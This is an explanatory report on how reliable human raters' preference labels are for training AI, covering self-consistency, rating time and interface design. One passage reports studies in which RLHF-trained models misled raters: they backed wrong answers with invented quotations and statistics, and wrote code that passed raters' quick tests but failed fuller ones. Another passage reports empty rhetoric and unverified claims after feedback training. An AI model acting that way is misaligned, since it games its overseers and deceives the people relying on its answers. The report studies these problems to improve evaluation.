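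Which labels were wrong also mattered. When Wu reversed 30% of labels at random, the smaller model ranked 20% of test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. When Wu instead reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores, it ranked 40% differently. This is worrying because raters are most likely to err on close pairs. But the test is harsher than anything raters would do by accident, since Wu reversed every label among the close pairs, and a rater who clicked at random would still get about half of them right. And Wu's evidence that weak preferences are easier to switch comes from the AI judges, not the human raters.

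### Confirmation screens

Nobody switches labels in a real rating project, but raters sometimes click the wrong button. A designer might try to catch these mistakes by showing Ruth the response she selected and asking her to confirm or explain it. If she meant to click A but clicked B, she would be in almost the same position as Wu's raters, looking at a response labeled as her choice that she had not preferred.

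Suppose a project collects 1,000 labels, and 30 of them are slips of this kind. If raters catch them at the rate in Wu's study, the screen will correct about three and leave 27. Each of the 27 will then have a confirmation, and perhaps a written justification, so a developer might trust them more. According to Wu, later experiments with faces found that people carried a switched preference into their next choices, so a careless confirmation could affect more than one label.

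The 91% figure applies only to a page that shows one response with no A or B label. Wu acknowledges that professional rating tools often keep both responses in view. With both visible, Ruth could compare them again instead of relying on memory, and she would probably notice more of her slips, but Wu did not test this. A review prompt that shows both responses and asks whether to keep A or change to B is therefore more promising than a page showing only one, though she may still keep her first answer out of habit.

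The question raters were asked may also matter. Wu asked why they had chosen a response, which presupposes that they had, and did not ask whether the record was correct. A rater who noticed the switch could report it at the time only in the box meant for her reasons.

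## How often raters disagree with themselves

Rating projects rarely show a rater the same pair on two different days, and the published retests of AI outputs are small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history. The same model wrote both responses, one with access to notes about the person and one without. Three days later, ten of these people judged a total of 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response as before in 51 pairs (68%).

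The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 57% to 79%, because there are so few pairs, and it would be wider if it allowed for differences between the ten people. They preferred the same response again 74% of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". That difference could be due to chance, but it is in the direction that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. People could also answer "about the same", and doing so the second time presumably counted as a disagreement, so someone answering at random would have agreed with themselves less than 50% of the time.

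### What 68% self-agreement could mean

At least three very different raters would agree with themselves on 68% of pairs:

- One rater has a fixed preference about every pair but reports it correctly only 80% of the time. She gives the same answer twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.
- Another has no preference on 64% of pairs and flips a coin, but is certain about the rest. Her self-agreement is 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68.
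- A third always reports exactly what she prefers, but between the two sessions she changes her mind for good about 32% of pairs.

A developer should treat each of these raters differently. Asking the first rater three times and taking her majority answer would recover her preference on 90% of pairs. Asking the second rater again would mostly produce more random answers. For the third, the developer should probably discard the old answers, because averaging them with the new ones would mix two sets of preferences.

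The three cases also put different limits on how well a model could predict the rater's answers. A perfect model would predict the first rater's next answer 80% of the time and the second rater's 68% of the time. It could predict the third rater's next answer every time if given her current preferences, but only 68% of the time if given only her old ones.

When raters have fixed preferences and report them with some noise, a model's accuracy can exceed their self-agreement, though people sometimes treat self-agreement as a ceiling. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of people's choices among pairs with a "much better" response, and people agreed with themselves on 74% of such pairs. If their preferences were fixed and their reports noisy, a perfect model would be right about 85% of the time, so the reward model would still have room to improve by about 12 points.

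### Correcting for chance

Raw self-agreement can be high just because a rater gives one answer most of the time. Suppose Ruth labels single responses as harmful or harmless, and calls 90% of them harmless without reading any. She would still agree with herself on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of repeated items. Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

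Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Ruth's careless harm labels have a kappa of 0, although she agrees with herself 82% of the time. When she picks between two responses and chooses each about equally often, chance agreement is 50%, so 68% self-agreement gives a kappa of 0.36. All three raters in the example would have that kappa, so kappa doesn't distinguish them.

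Plain kappa counts a change from 4 to 5 on a rating scale the same as a change from 1 to 5. Quadratic weighted kappa weights each change by the square of its size, so a four-point change counts 16 times as much as a one-point change.

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) used weighted kappa for a retest after six months. A representative of a disability organisation scored AI-generated images from 1 to 5 for how well they portrayed the community, and later rescored some of them. The kappa was 0.54, which means the average squared change was 46% of what unrelated scores would have produced. Most changes were of one point.

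The researchers looked at some of the images whose scores had changed and concluded that the rater's judgement had become more refined. The rater had lowered several scores, apparently after noticing errors such as a blindfold on a blind person or a cane in the wrong setting. The rater also had fewer images to score in the second round and may have looked more carefully.

This is plausible, but a high score that was partly luck would also tend to fall on a second rating. The best evidence would come from showing the rater both scores and asking which one was right. The result also comes from only one rater, so it is weak evidence of how stable other people's scores would be after six months.

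### What a third session adds

With two sessions, a researcher can't distinguish noise from a lasting change of mind. A third session helps because noise causes equal disagreement between any two sessions, while a lasting change makes the answers before it differ from those after it.

| What happens | Sessions 1 and 2 agree | Sessions 2 and 3 agree | Sessions 1 and 3 agree | All three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
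| Fixed preferences, reported correctly 80% of the time | 68% | 68% | 68% | 52% |
| Coin flips on 64% of pairs | 68% | 68% | 68% | 52% |
| 32% of preferences change after session 1, then none | 68% | 100% | 68% | 68% |
| A random 32% change after each session | 68% | 68% | 56% | 46% |

If Ruth changes her mind once and then settles, her second and third answers match, but if she keeps changing her mind, her answers agree less often as the gap between sessions grows.

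Three sessions are still too few to distinguish a rater who reports every preference with some noise from one who answers at random on some pairs. Over ten sessions, the first rater would give her usual answer about eight times on every pair, while the second would give the same answer all ten times on the pairs she was certain about and split roughly evenly on the rest.

Real raters' answers probably reflect both noise and lasting changes of mind, and a researcher can estimate both by repeating some pairs within a session as well as between sessions. Suppose Ruth reports her preference correctly 80% of the time and also changes her mind for good about 20% of pairs between sessions. She would agree with herself on 68% of the pairs she saw twice in one session, but on only 61% of those she saw once in each session. These figures assume that she doesn't remember her earlier answers, but she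 is more likely to remember them within a session.

### Six pairs of kidney patients

In their study of who should get a kidney, Keswani and colleagues repeated pairs of hypothetical patients within and between sessions. Participants read eight features of each patient, such as the years of life a transplant would add, how many children depended on them and their past violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs and took about 22 minutes, and sessions were about two days apart on average. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session.

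Of the 1,410 participants, the researchers analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. Only 132 completed all five. People who keep coming back may be more careful than those who drop out, so a typical group of raters could be less stable than this one.

On average, people departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most stable on the two easy pairs, in which seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. The harder pairs had equal numbers of features favouring each patient.

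These percentages can't be compared directly with the 32% disagreement in the chatbot retest, which looks much worse. They measure how consistently people gave their usual answer, while the retest measured how often two answers from the same person disagreed. Someone who gives her usual answer 80% of the time will disagree with herself on 32% of retests. Answers on the hardest kidney pairs may therefore have been about as unstable as those in the chatbot retest, though this conversion is rough because some people were more stable than others.

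Comparing people's answers with their own most common answer makes them look more stable than they are, because the most common answer is calculated from those same answers. Someone who flipped a coin six times would match her most common result 66% of the time on average. Instability of 20% is therefore high, since even pure guessing would produce only 34%.

Keswani and colleagues used each person's answers to other pairs to estimate how much priority she gave each patient, and therefore how difficult each pair was for her. People's answers were less stable when the two priorities were close, when they weighed more features, and when they took longer over the repeated pairs relative to their own fastest and slowest times. We would expect the link with time if slow answers are often close calls.

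### Did the participants change their minds?

To look for lasting change, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's 60 answers in each session. They used a person's models from two sessions to predict answers for the same 10,000 random pairs of patients, then measured how often the predictions matched, with a correction for chance like the one in kappa. The match was lower for sessions further apart, which suggests that some people's preferences drifted, but the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.12).

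They then divided people into four groups by whether their repeated answers and their fitted models were more or less stable than the median.

| Repeated answers | Fitted models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | Relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 | Did the same, but began by weighing more features |
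| Less stable | More stable | 55 | Kept weighing many features in much the same way |
| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | Weighed many features and kept changing how much each one counted |

The four groups showed three patterns of change, with the first two groups sharing one. People in those two groups may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers better, or they may have got tired and started taking a shortcut, which would make those answers worse. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone can't show which happened.

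The last group is also hard to interpret. These people may have been rethinking how much each feature should count, or they may have been answering carelessly. They answered faster than the third group, which perhaps makes carelessness more likely. The change in their fitted weights doesn't show which explanation is right, because noisy answers would also make the weights vary from session to session.

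Instability made people harder to predict. Neural networks each trained on one person's answers had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the last group than for the first. The gap was only 5 points for GPT-2, a small language model trained on everyone's answers together, but GPT-2 made more errors than the individual networks in every group.

For the last group, prediction errors increased with the number of questions since training, clearly so when the researchers trained the network on the first, third or fourth session. Noise would make a person hard to predict, but not increasingly so over time. The increase is therefore better evidence of real change than the high error rate, though growing tiredness or boredom could also produce it.

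### The earlier kidney study

A smaller study by some of the same researchers, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), shows two of the problems with these results more clearly. Participants answered questions about similar patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The analysis covered 19 people in one experiment and 52 in another. On controversial pairs, people departed from their usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time. In the larger experiment, they almost never did so on uncontroversial pairs.

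Fitted models can disagree even when the person never changes. Boerstler and colleagues simulated a participant who followed a strict rule without error, and fitted a model to each session's answers. These models agreed on only 88% to 90% of pairs, because 60 answers are not enough to determine a rule exactly. For the real participants, agreement averaged 80% to 85%. So perhaps half or more of the disagreement between a real person's models came from the fitting rather than from a change in the person.

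In the larger experiment, most departures from a participant's usual answer were probably not misclicks. A window told participants which patient they were about to choose and let them go back. They went back in fewer than 2% of trials, but departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time on the controversial pairs. The window would not have caught misclicks, though, if people clicked through it without reading it.

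Boerstler and colleagues found no sign that slow answers were more reliable. In the larger experiment, stability was 93.1% across all repeated pairs and 92.1% when they counted only answers that took at least nine seconds. On one controversial pair, answers that differed from a person's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for answers that matched it.

### Answers without opinions

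The kidney participants might have been unsure, but most people would have some view about who should get a kidney. On some other questions, people may answer without having any view. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people were asked the same survey question at different times, their answers on several political issues were only weakly related. He concluded that many of them had no opinion to report. Researchers call answers given without an opinion non-attitudes.

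Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four types of response that a rater might give:

- A non-attitude carries no information about what she values.
- A constructed preference carries some information but may not hold in another context.
- A measurement artifact comes from a problem with the task, such as a misread response or a misunderstood scale.
- A genuine preference reflects something she values, though it may still be weak or unsettled.

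They applied these types to PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses. They found 44 cases in which a person gave the same response to the same prompt scores that differed by at least 15 points on a scale of about 100. In one example, a rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. The researchers read this as a constructed preference. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on how the person looked at it. Another person gave 47 and then 1 to a response that only repeated the question, probably because they had not read it the first time.

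These figures can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent. If 25 of 44 inconsistent cases are non-attitudes, the share among all ratings could still be tiny. People who have no opinion but always click 50 wouldn't appear in the sample.

The classification also depends heavily on the researchers' judgement. They counted a case as a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a reason to prefer one score to another, so it isn't surprising that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar remarks fell into that category, though a rater might have scored a greeting low after a frustrating conversation and high after a good one. The researchers acknowledge that others might classify borderline cases differently.

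### Changing the wording

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts are, from 0 to 100. Nobody scored the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts that made the same request in different words, and found three pairs. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two scores for a pair were more than 30 points apart.

One pair of differently worded requests asked for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Among people who scored both versions, 24% gave scores more than 30 points apart, and one person gave 100 to one version and 0 to the other. The average fell from 80 to 65 between versions, so the wording seems to have pushed many people in the same direction. On a pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of people gave very different scores, but the averages were 48 and 49. The individual changes largely cancelled out, which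 looks more like noise.

On the third pair, about the education of executives at Goldman Sachs, only 5% gave very different scores. Hardly anyone thinks that question is harmful, so there was little room for disagreement. To isolate the effect of wording, a researcher would also have to repeat prompts unchanged. If 20% of people changed their scores by more than 30 points on an identical prompt about software, the new wording would explain very little.

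### The harm verdicts that flip

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that, for 18.6% of prompts, filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether the prompt is harmful. The filter compared how much a person's scores varied across different prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts that the same person had scored. It did not use repeated ratings, so the 18.6% figure doesn't show how many verdicts depend on people who contradict themselves.

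A careful rater can look inconsistent by this measure. Suppose five prompts about cruelty to animals range from teasing to torture. A rater who scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 95 varies much more within the theme than one who gives all five 95, even if both would give the same scores next month. Filtering by this measure may therefore remove people who make fine distinctions along with people who answer carelessly.

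People with below-median inconsistency scored prompts 13 points higher for harm on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. The difference could also be partly because people who score almost everything in a harmful category near the top of the scale have little room to vary within it.

The size of the effect is uncertain too. To get the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority. In their detailed results, 17 verdicts changed when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% may combine both sets of changes, in which case dropping the inconsistent raters accounts for only part of it. The result still shows that a five-person verdict can depend a lot on which five people are drawn. A developer couldn't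 easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance, because age, politics, education and other traits explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency.

### Tiredness and distress

A rater's answers can also change with her state. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress or repeated exposure to distressing material could gradually shift what raters prefer. They think strained raters might come to favour responses that offer immediate comfort over those that move on to advice. This shift would favour A on the tenant's question.

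Raters who work for the same company often have similar hours and see similar material, so their states could shift their answers in the same direction. Collecting more labels would not remove a shared shift, whereas random shifts would mostly cancel out. In one of the paper's illustrations, strain affects 20% of labels and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response, which raises its overall share from 50% to 53%. A Bradley–Terry model would learn a score gap of 0.12 between two responses that unstrained raters like equally.

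Similar conditions would also make the shift harder to measure. If raters work in groups of 200 and their answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers as examples, and nobody has measured this correlation among people who compare AI responses.

The evidence for the shift is indirect and comes mainly from content moderators, who often see violent and abusive material and report serious strain. Raters who compare chatbot responses may see much less of this material. Evidence that a job is distressing also doesn't show that it changes which response people prefer.

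Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan to study AI models rather than raters, so their study wouldn't settle this. They propose to give 200 prompts to three versions of an open model, Tulu 3, and measure features such as how soon each response offers comfort and how often it suggests professional help. They want to find out whether they can measure these features reliably and whether the features vary between prompts and versions as expected. To test the main claim, they would need records of what individual raters saw and chose over time, which companies rarely share, or an experiment that changed raters' working conditions.

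A retest could easily miss the problem if Ruth always saw the repeated pairs at the end of a shift, because she would be equally tired both times. Showing her some pairs both early and late in the same shift would be a simple way to check whether tiredness affects her answers.

### What self-agreement can't show

Memory can raise self-agreement without making the answers more accurate. Suppose Ruth reports her preferences correctly 80% of the time, but remembers and repeats her first answer on 40% of the pairs she sees again. Her self-agreement rises from 68% to 81%, while her accuracy stays at 80%. Wu's experiment on choice blindness suggests that remembering her reasons may be enough to raise self-agreement.

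Habits and constant biases raise self-agreement too, whether a rater always clicks the longer response or always takes "helpful" to mean "informative".

Consistent people don't necessarily understand their own choices either. At the end of their last session, Keswani and colleagues asked participants how much each feature had influenced them. By one of three measures, the people with the most stable answers described their choices least accurately, because they used only a few features but said that more had mattered. The difference was borderline significant and didn't appear on the other two measures, but it is a reason not to assume that a stable rater would endorse the rule she follows.

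A few repeated pairs also give only a rough estimate of an individual rater's self-agreement. If Ruth's true self-agreement is 68% and she repeats 20 pairs, her measured score could easily fall between about 48% and 88%. A developer who dismissed everyone below 60% would therefore dismiss many ordinary raters by chance.

Ghafouri and colleagues describe consistency as necessary but not sufficient for a valid measure of preferences. That seems right over short periods, but over longer ones a rater may contradict herself because she has learned something.

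## Rating time and accuracy where there is a right answer

A rater can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. Nobody can show that Ruth is wrong about the tenant's question, because the choice between sympathy and a list is partly a matter of taste. For the same reason, the deadline experiments on gambles and gifts could show only that hurried answers were different. Other rating tasks have right answers, such as whether a response gives the correct deadline for filing a claim or whether a program runs. If raters are right more often on these tasks after two minutes than after ten seconds, the extra time has improved their answers, whether or not they think so.

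Designers tend to assume that slower answers are better, for both questions of fact and questions of preference. Factual tasks test that assumption, though they can't show how long Ruth should spend weighing warmth against clear steps.

### Half a minute per news story

Search engine developers need many judgements of whether a document is relevant to a search, and rater time is expensive. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, tested how far they could cut that time. They expected time limits to save money and were surprised that the labels also seemed to improve. The labels were best at 25 to 30 seconds per document.

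Maddalena's thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, describes the four experiments in full. Raters in the United States and India read a description of a search topic and rated eight news stories on a four-point scale from not relevant to highly relevant. The researchers compared the raters' majority answers with labels that a group of master's students had given the same stories years before. These labels are less certain than a fact such as a filing deadline, since the students' agreement with the official assessors had a kappa of between 0.55 and 0.77, depending on how the researchers reduced the four-point scale to two points.

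| Time rule | Kappa with the students' labels, US raters | Kappa, Indian raters |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| At most 30 seconds | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| At most 15 seconds | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Exactly 30 seconds | 0.61 | 0.50 |

A time limit alone made almost no difference to accuracy. Accuracy rose much more when the story stayed on the screen for exactly 30 seconds and raters could not answer sooner, which combines a time limit with an enforced wait. Even then, only the American raters improved much. The wait may have helped more than the limit, although the paper's subtitle refers to "the unexpected benefits of limiting the time to judge".

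The peak at 25 to 30 seconds is also less sharp than it sounds. Among American raters, kappa was 0.60 at 21.5 seconds, 0.54 at 25, 0.61 at 30 and 0.48 at 50, and with only 40 stories, some of this variation is probably chance. The researchers also kept the total rater time per story at 150 seconds, which allowed 25 raters at six seconds each, five at 30 seconds, but only three at 50. A majority vote is less accurate with fewer raters. On a question with two options, if each rater is right 70% of the time, a majority of five is right 84% of the time and a majority of three 78%. When Maddalena compared three raters at every duration, quality rose until about 30 seconds and then roughly levelled off.

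A limit could still help. With no limit, half of the judgements took about 13 seconds or less, but the slowest took about ten minutes. Agreement with the students was highest for judgements that took roughly 5 to 25 seconds. Maddalena suggests that the very fast raters were not trying and that many of the slow ones were doing something else at the same time. Showing each story for exactly 30 seconds restrains both groups. But some slow raters were probably struggling with a hard story, and taking it away doesn't help them.

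When stories disappeared after three or seven seconds, raters typically answered after the text had gone. Agreement was lower with a three-second limit than with a 15-second one. It was also clearly lower on the two most technical topics, ultraviolet damage to the eyes and carbon monoxide poisoning. Maddalena concludes that short limits may suit general topics better.

In a later experiment, Rahbariasl (2018, *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior*) gave people 15, 30 or 60 seconds to judge each document's relevance. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the limits, though people worked faster under the tighter ones. Some participants saw only the paragraph that software had picked as most relevant, and judgments based on these paragraphs were at least as accurate as those based on whole documents. People reading a full document therefore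 probably spent most of their time finding the right paragraph.

For some tasks a couple of seconds is enough. In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, Lim, Larson and colleagues (2025) showed 30 raters photographs of dogs for 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds and asked for the breed. The raters could take as long as they liked to click after the photograph disappeared. The time limit had less effect as it grew longer, and a majority vote kept the labels accurate and identified the photographs that needed a longer look. The study is small, with ten raters per limit. It also concerns recognition, where looking longer soon stops helping, whereas a rater checking a long response may find the error only in the last paragraph.

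### Predicting a slow answer from a fast one

If a fast answer usually matches the slow one, a project can save its raters' time for the cases where it doesn't. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) collected both from the same people. On estimation questions, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, people had 15 seconds to give a probability, then another 60 seconds and another 180 seconds to change it, without looking anything up. For political claims, such as whether a congressman had voted for a particular jet engine, the steps were 30, 90 and 360 seconds, and people could search the web.

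The researchers scored each answer by its squared error. Someone who gives 80% to a true statement has an error of 0.04, and someone who always says 50% has an error of 0.25. Slow answers were significantly more accurate on average, but by less than Evans and colleagues had hoped. Many questions were so easy that people were already nearly certain, and others were so hard that people were still close to 50% at the end.

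People who began near 50% often became more confident, while those who were confident after a few seconds were less likely to change. The design could partly explain both patterns, because people were revising an answer they had already given, as in Bago and De Neys's moral dilemmas. People could also stop early, so some "slow" answers took less than 30 seconds.

Evans and colleagues then tried to predict slow answers with software that learned from many fast answers and few slow ones. Predicting 50% for every slow answer gave an error of 0.138 on the estimation questions. A statistical model trained on all the available slow answers reduced the error to 0.098. When the researchers hid 97% of the slow answers, the error was 0.114, so the model kept about 60% of its advantage over predicting 50%. On political claims it kept about 70%, although its advantage there was small even with all the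 slow answers.

This suggests that a project could collect mostly fast labels, and slow ones only where the fast ones are uncertain. But Evans and colleagues describe their own dataset as a poor test of the idea, because it was small and they could not separate differences between people from noise.

Predicting someone's slow answer also doesn't necessarily mean predicting the right one. On the estimation questions, though not on the political claims, other people's answers predicted a person's slow answer better than the correct answer did, presumably because people found the same questions hard and made the same mistakes. A confident fast answer that someone still holds after four minutes of thought may still be wrong, particularly if somebody has given them a good argument for it.

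### Persuasive answers to questions raters can't check

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave 194 online judges 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words, too little time to read it, and asked them which of two answers to a question about the story was right (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, 2022). In pilot rounds with other judges, limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds made almost no difference to accuracy, and people did slightly worse with 120 seconds than with 90.

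More time might still improve accuracy. The story takes 20 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so doubling the limit from 60 to 120 seconds lets a judge read 10% of it instead of 5%, which will rarely be enough to reach the relevant passage. Most of the 194 judges answered before their 90 seconds ran out, and judges who spent longer on average were no more accurate.

Short excerpts helped more. People who had read the whole story picked out a few lines in support of each answer, and judges who saw these lines did better than judges who had only the story. Adding a written argument for each answer did not help further.

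AI outputs often come with an argument, and training can make the argument more convincing without making the answer more correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with small language models that answered questions about stories or wrote programs. It compared each model before and after training on a reward meant to imitate human approval. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

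| Task and reward used in training | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Overall, raters approved more of the trained models' outputs, although these were hardly more correct. The raters hadn't become lazier, since they used the full three minutes for both versions of the story model and spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds, compared with 540).

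The trained models were better at producing answers that passed the checks raters had time for. In the story task, they supported wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics, and kept their arguments consistent. The students checked programs mainly by writing a few simple tests. One program written after training passed every test the rater wrote but 27% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58% for the version written before training.

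Wen and colleagues did not include a group with no time limit, so their experiment can't show how many of these errors were due to the limit. There was also a problem with the training procedure. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in about 87% of cases. The reward model never saw the story at all. Under these conditions, a model can learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones.

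When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. They retested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the part with human raters. In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team said they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text.

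The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training produces misleading models, but the raters still approved more wrong answers when the arguments were better. The reply suggests a narrower reading that seems right, in which training will favour whatever looks correct if neither the raters nor the reward model can check the facts. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in other tests. After training on feedback, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating, but the model made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric in a marketplace scenario.

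The raters in Wen's experiment could only consult the story or run the program, while participants in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) could go online to research long answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. After their research, they were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. A group that also had GPT-4's guidance on how to check its claims became more confident in wrong answers too.

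Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that fits what one already thinks. Someone who has just read a fluent answer from a system that is usually right will tend to search for support, and can usually find some on the web. More time for research gives them more opportunity to find it.

Raters in 2026 judge models far stronger than GPT-4, and none of these studies gave one group more time than another to judge long answers from a current model. The problem could well be worse now, because raters have more reason to trust a model that makes fewer mistakes, and the mistakes that remain are probably harder to spot.

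### Holding back the AI's advice

If people look for support for an answer they have already seen, a designer could make them think before they see it. In medicine and aviation, checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to these fields, where it is called cognitive forcing. The same issue arises when rating tools show a suggested label or an AI's critique beside the responses.

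In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three alternatives to showing AI advice immediately. The 199 online participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation at once. Others answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or saw it only if they clicked a button. Another group had no AI.

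| | No AI | Advice at once | Advice delayed or on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Delaying the AI's advice made people less likely to follow it when it was wrong. They still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI, and their accuracy over all the questions hardly changed.

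The last two results are consistent if the delay also made people ignore some good advice. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of questions, the averages imply that when it was right, people who saw its advice at once were right about 72% of the time, compared with 67% for those who had the delay. The delay therefore raised accuracy by about 19 points on the questions the AI got wrong and lowered it by about 5 points on the rest, so the two effects nearly cancel out.

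Whether that trade is worth making depends on how often the AI is wrong. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong half the time, the delay would raise overall accuracy from about 40% to 47%. With an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time, the delay would lower accuracy from about 69% to 65%. A developer might still accept that loss, because it may be hiring raters specifically to catch the AI's few errors.

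Recchia and colleagues found something similar in another experiment with 192 people. Half of them read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. This made them more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but gave them no advantage overall.

Later tests of forcing designs have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of becoming violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that in some studies the designs may have increased people's reliance on the AI. Users also tend to dislike the designs that work best, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*.

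A delay gives people a chance to form their own view, but they may not take it. Someone who stares at a message for 30 seconds and then reads the advice is in much the same position as someone who saw the advice immediately. Asking for an answer first at least leaves a record of what the rater thought without help. But if she can't work out the answer, her first attempt will be a guess, and she will have good reason to abandon it when the AI disagrees.

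### Time spent checking

Extra time improves a factual label if the rater has a way to find the error and uses the time to do so. Suppose Ruth judges 100 pairs in which one response gives the wrong deadline for filing a claim. She knows the right deadline in ten of them, and looking up any of the others takes a minute. With a limit of 30 seconds per pair, she catches ten errors. If she has to wait two minutes before answering but has no search box, she still catches ten. If she has two minutes and a search box, and looks up half of the deadlines she doesn't know, she catches 55.

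Now suppose the model has learned to cite an invented section of the housing code for each wrong deadline. The citations look so thorough that Ruth checks only one in five of the deadlines she doesn't know. She catches 28 errors, although she has as much time as before. She will catch even fewer if, when she does search, she types in the invented section number and skims for anything that seems to match.

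A designer can also make checking quicker. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies, with 731 people in total, in which an AI's explanations made people less likely to accept its mistakes only when checking the explanation took less effort than solving the problem. Parrish's excerpts and Rahbariasl's single paragraphs probably helped for the same reason, since people could read the evidence in the time available. But if the model that wrote the response also chooses the excerpt, the rater may see only the lines that support a wrong answer.

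A link to the local law beside each response to the tenant's question might let Ruth check a deadline in 15 seconds. She would then have more of her two minutes to judge A's sympathy and B's list, which she can't look up.

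## Building and testing a rating interface

Most of the evidence on waits and review prompts comes from people choosing gambles, bags of flour or vaccines. A labelling team could test whether either would improve its labels by running a trial on its own raters. The trial would take about three weeks and look much like ordinary work.

### Five versions of the screen

The team randomly assigns each rater, rather than each pair, to one version of the screen for the first session, because a rater who has just had to check one pair may check the next one unprompted. All groups judge the same pairs, with the sides shuffled, and every rater clicks "I've read both" before answering.

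| Group | What Ruth sees in the first session |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | She answers as soon as she has read both responses |
| Visible wait | After she has read both, they stay on the screen for 30 seconds before she can answer |
| Blank wait | She waits 30 seconds on an empty page, then reads and answers |
| Neutral review | After her answer: "Please read both responses again and give your final answer" |
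| Specific check | After her answer: "Copy the sentence in each response that the tenant should act on first, then give your final answer" |

The blank wait is the delay control that Imas and colleagues used. The visible wait starts only once Ruth has finished reading, because greying out the button for the first 30 seconds would not have delayed most raters in the study by He and colleagues, where the typical judgement took 47 or 48 seconds. Ruth could still click "I've read both" immediately and read during the wait, so the software should record when she clicks. He and colleagues found that logging such events added nothing to the cost of a label.

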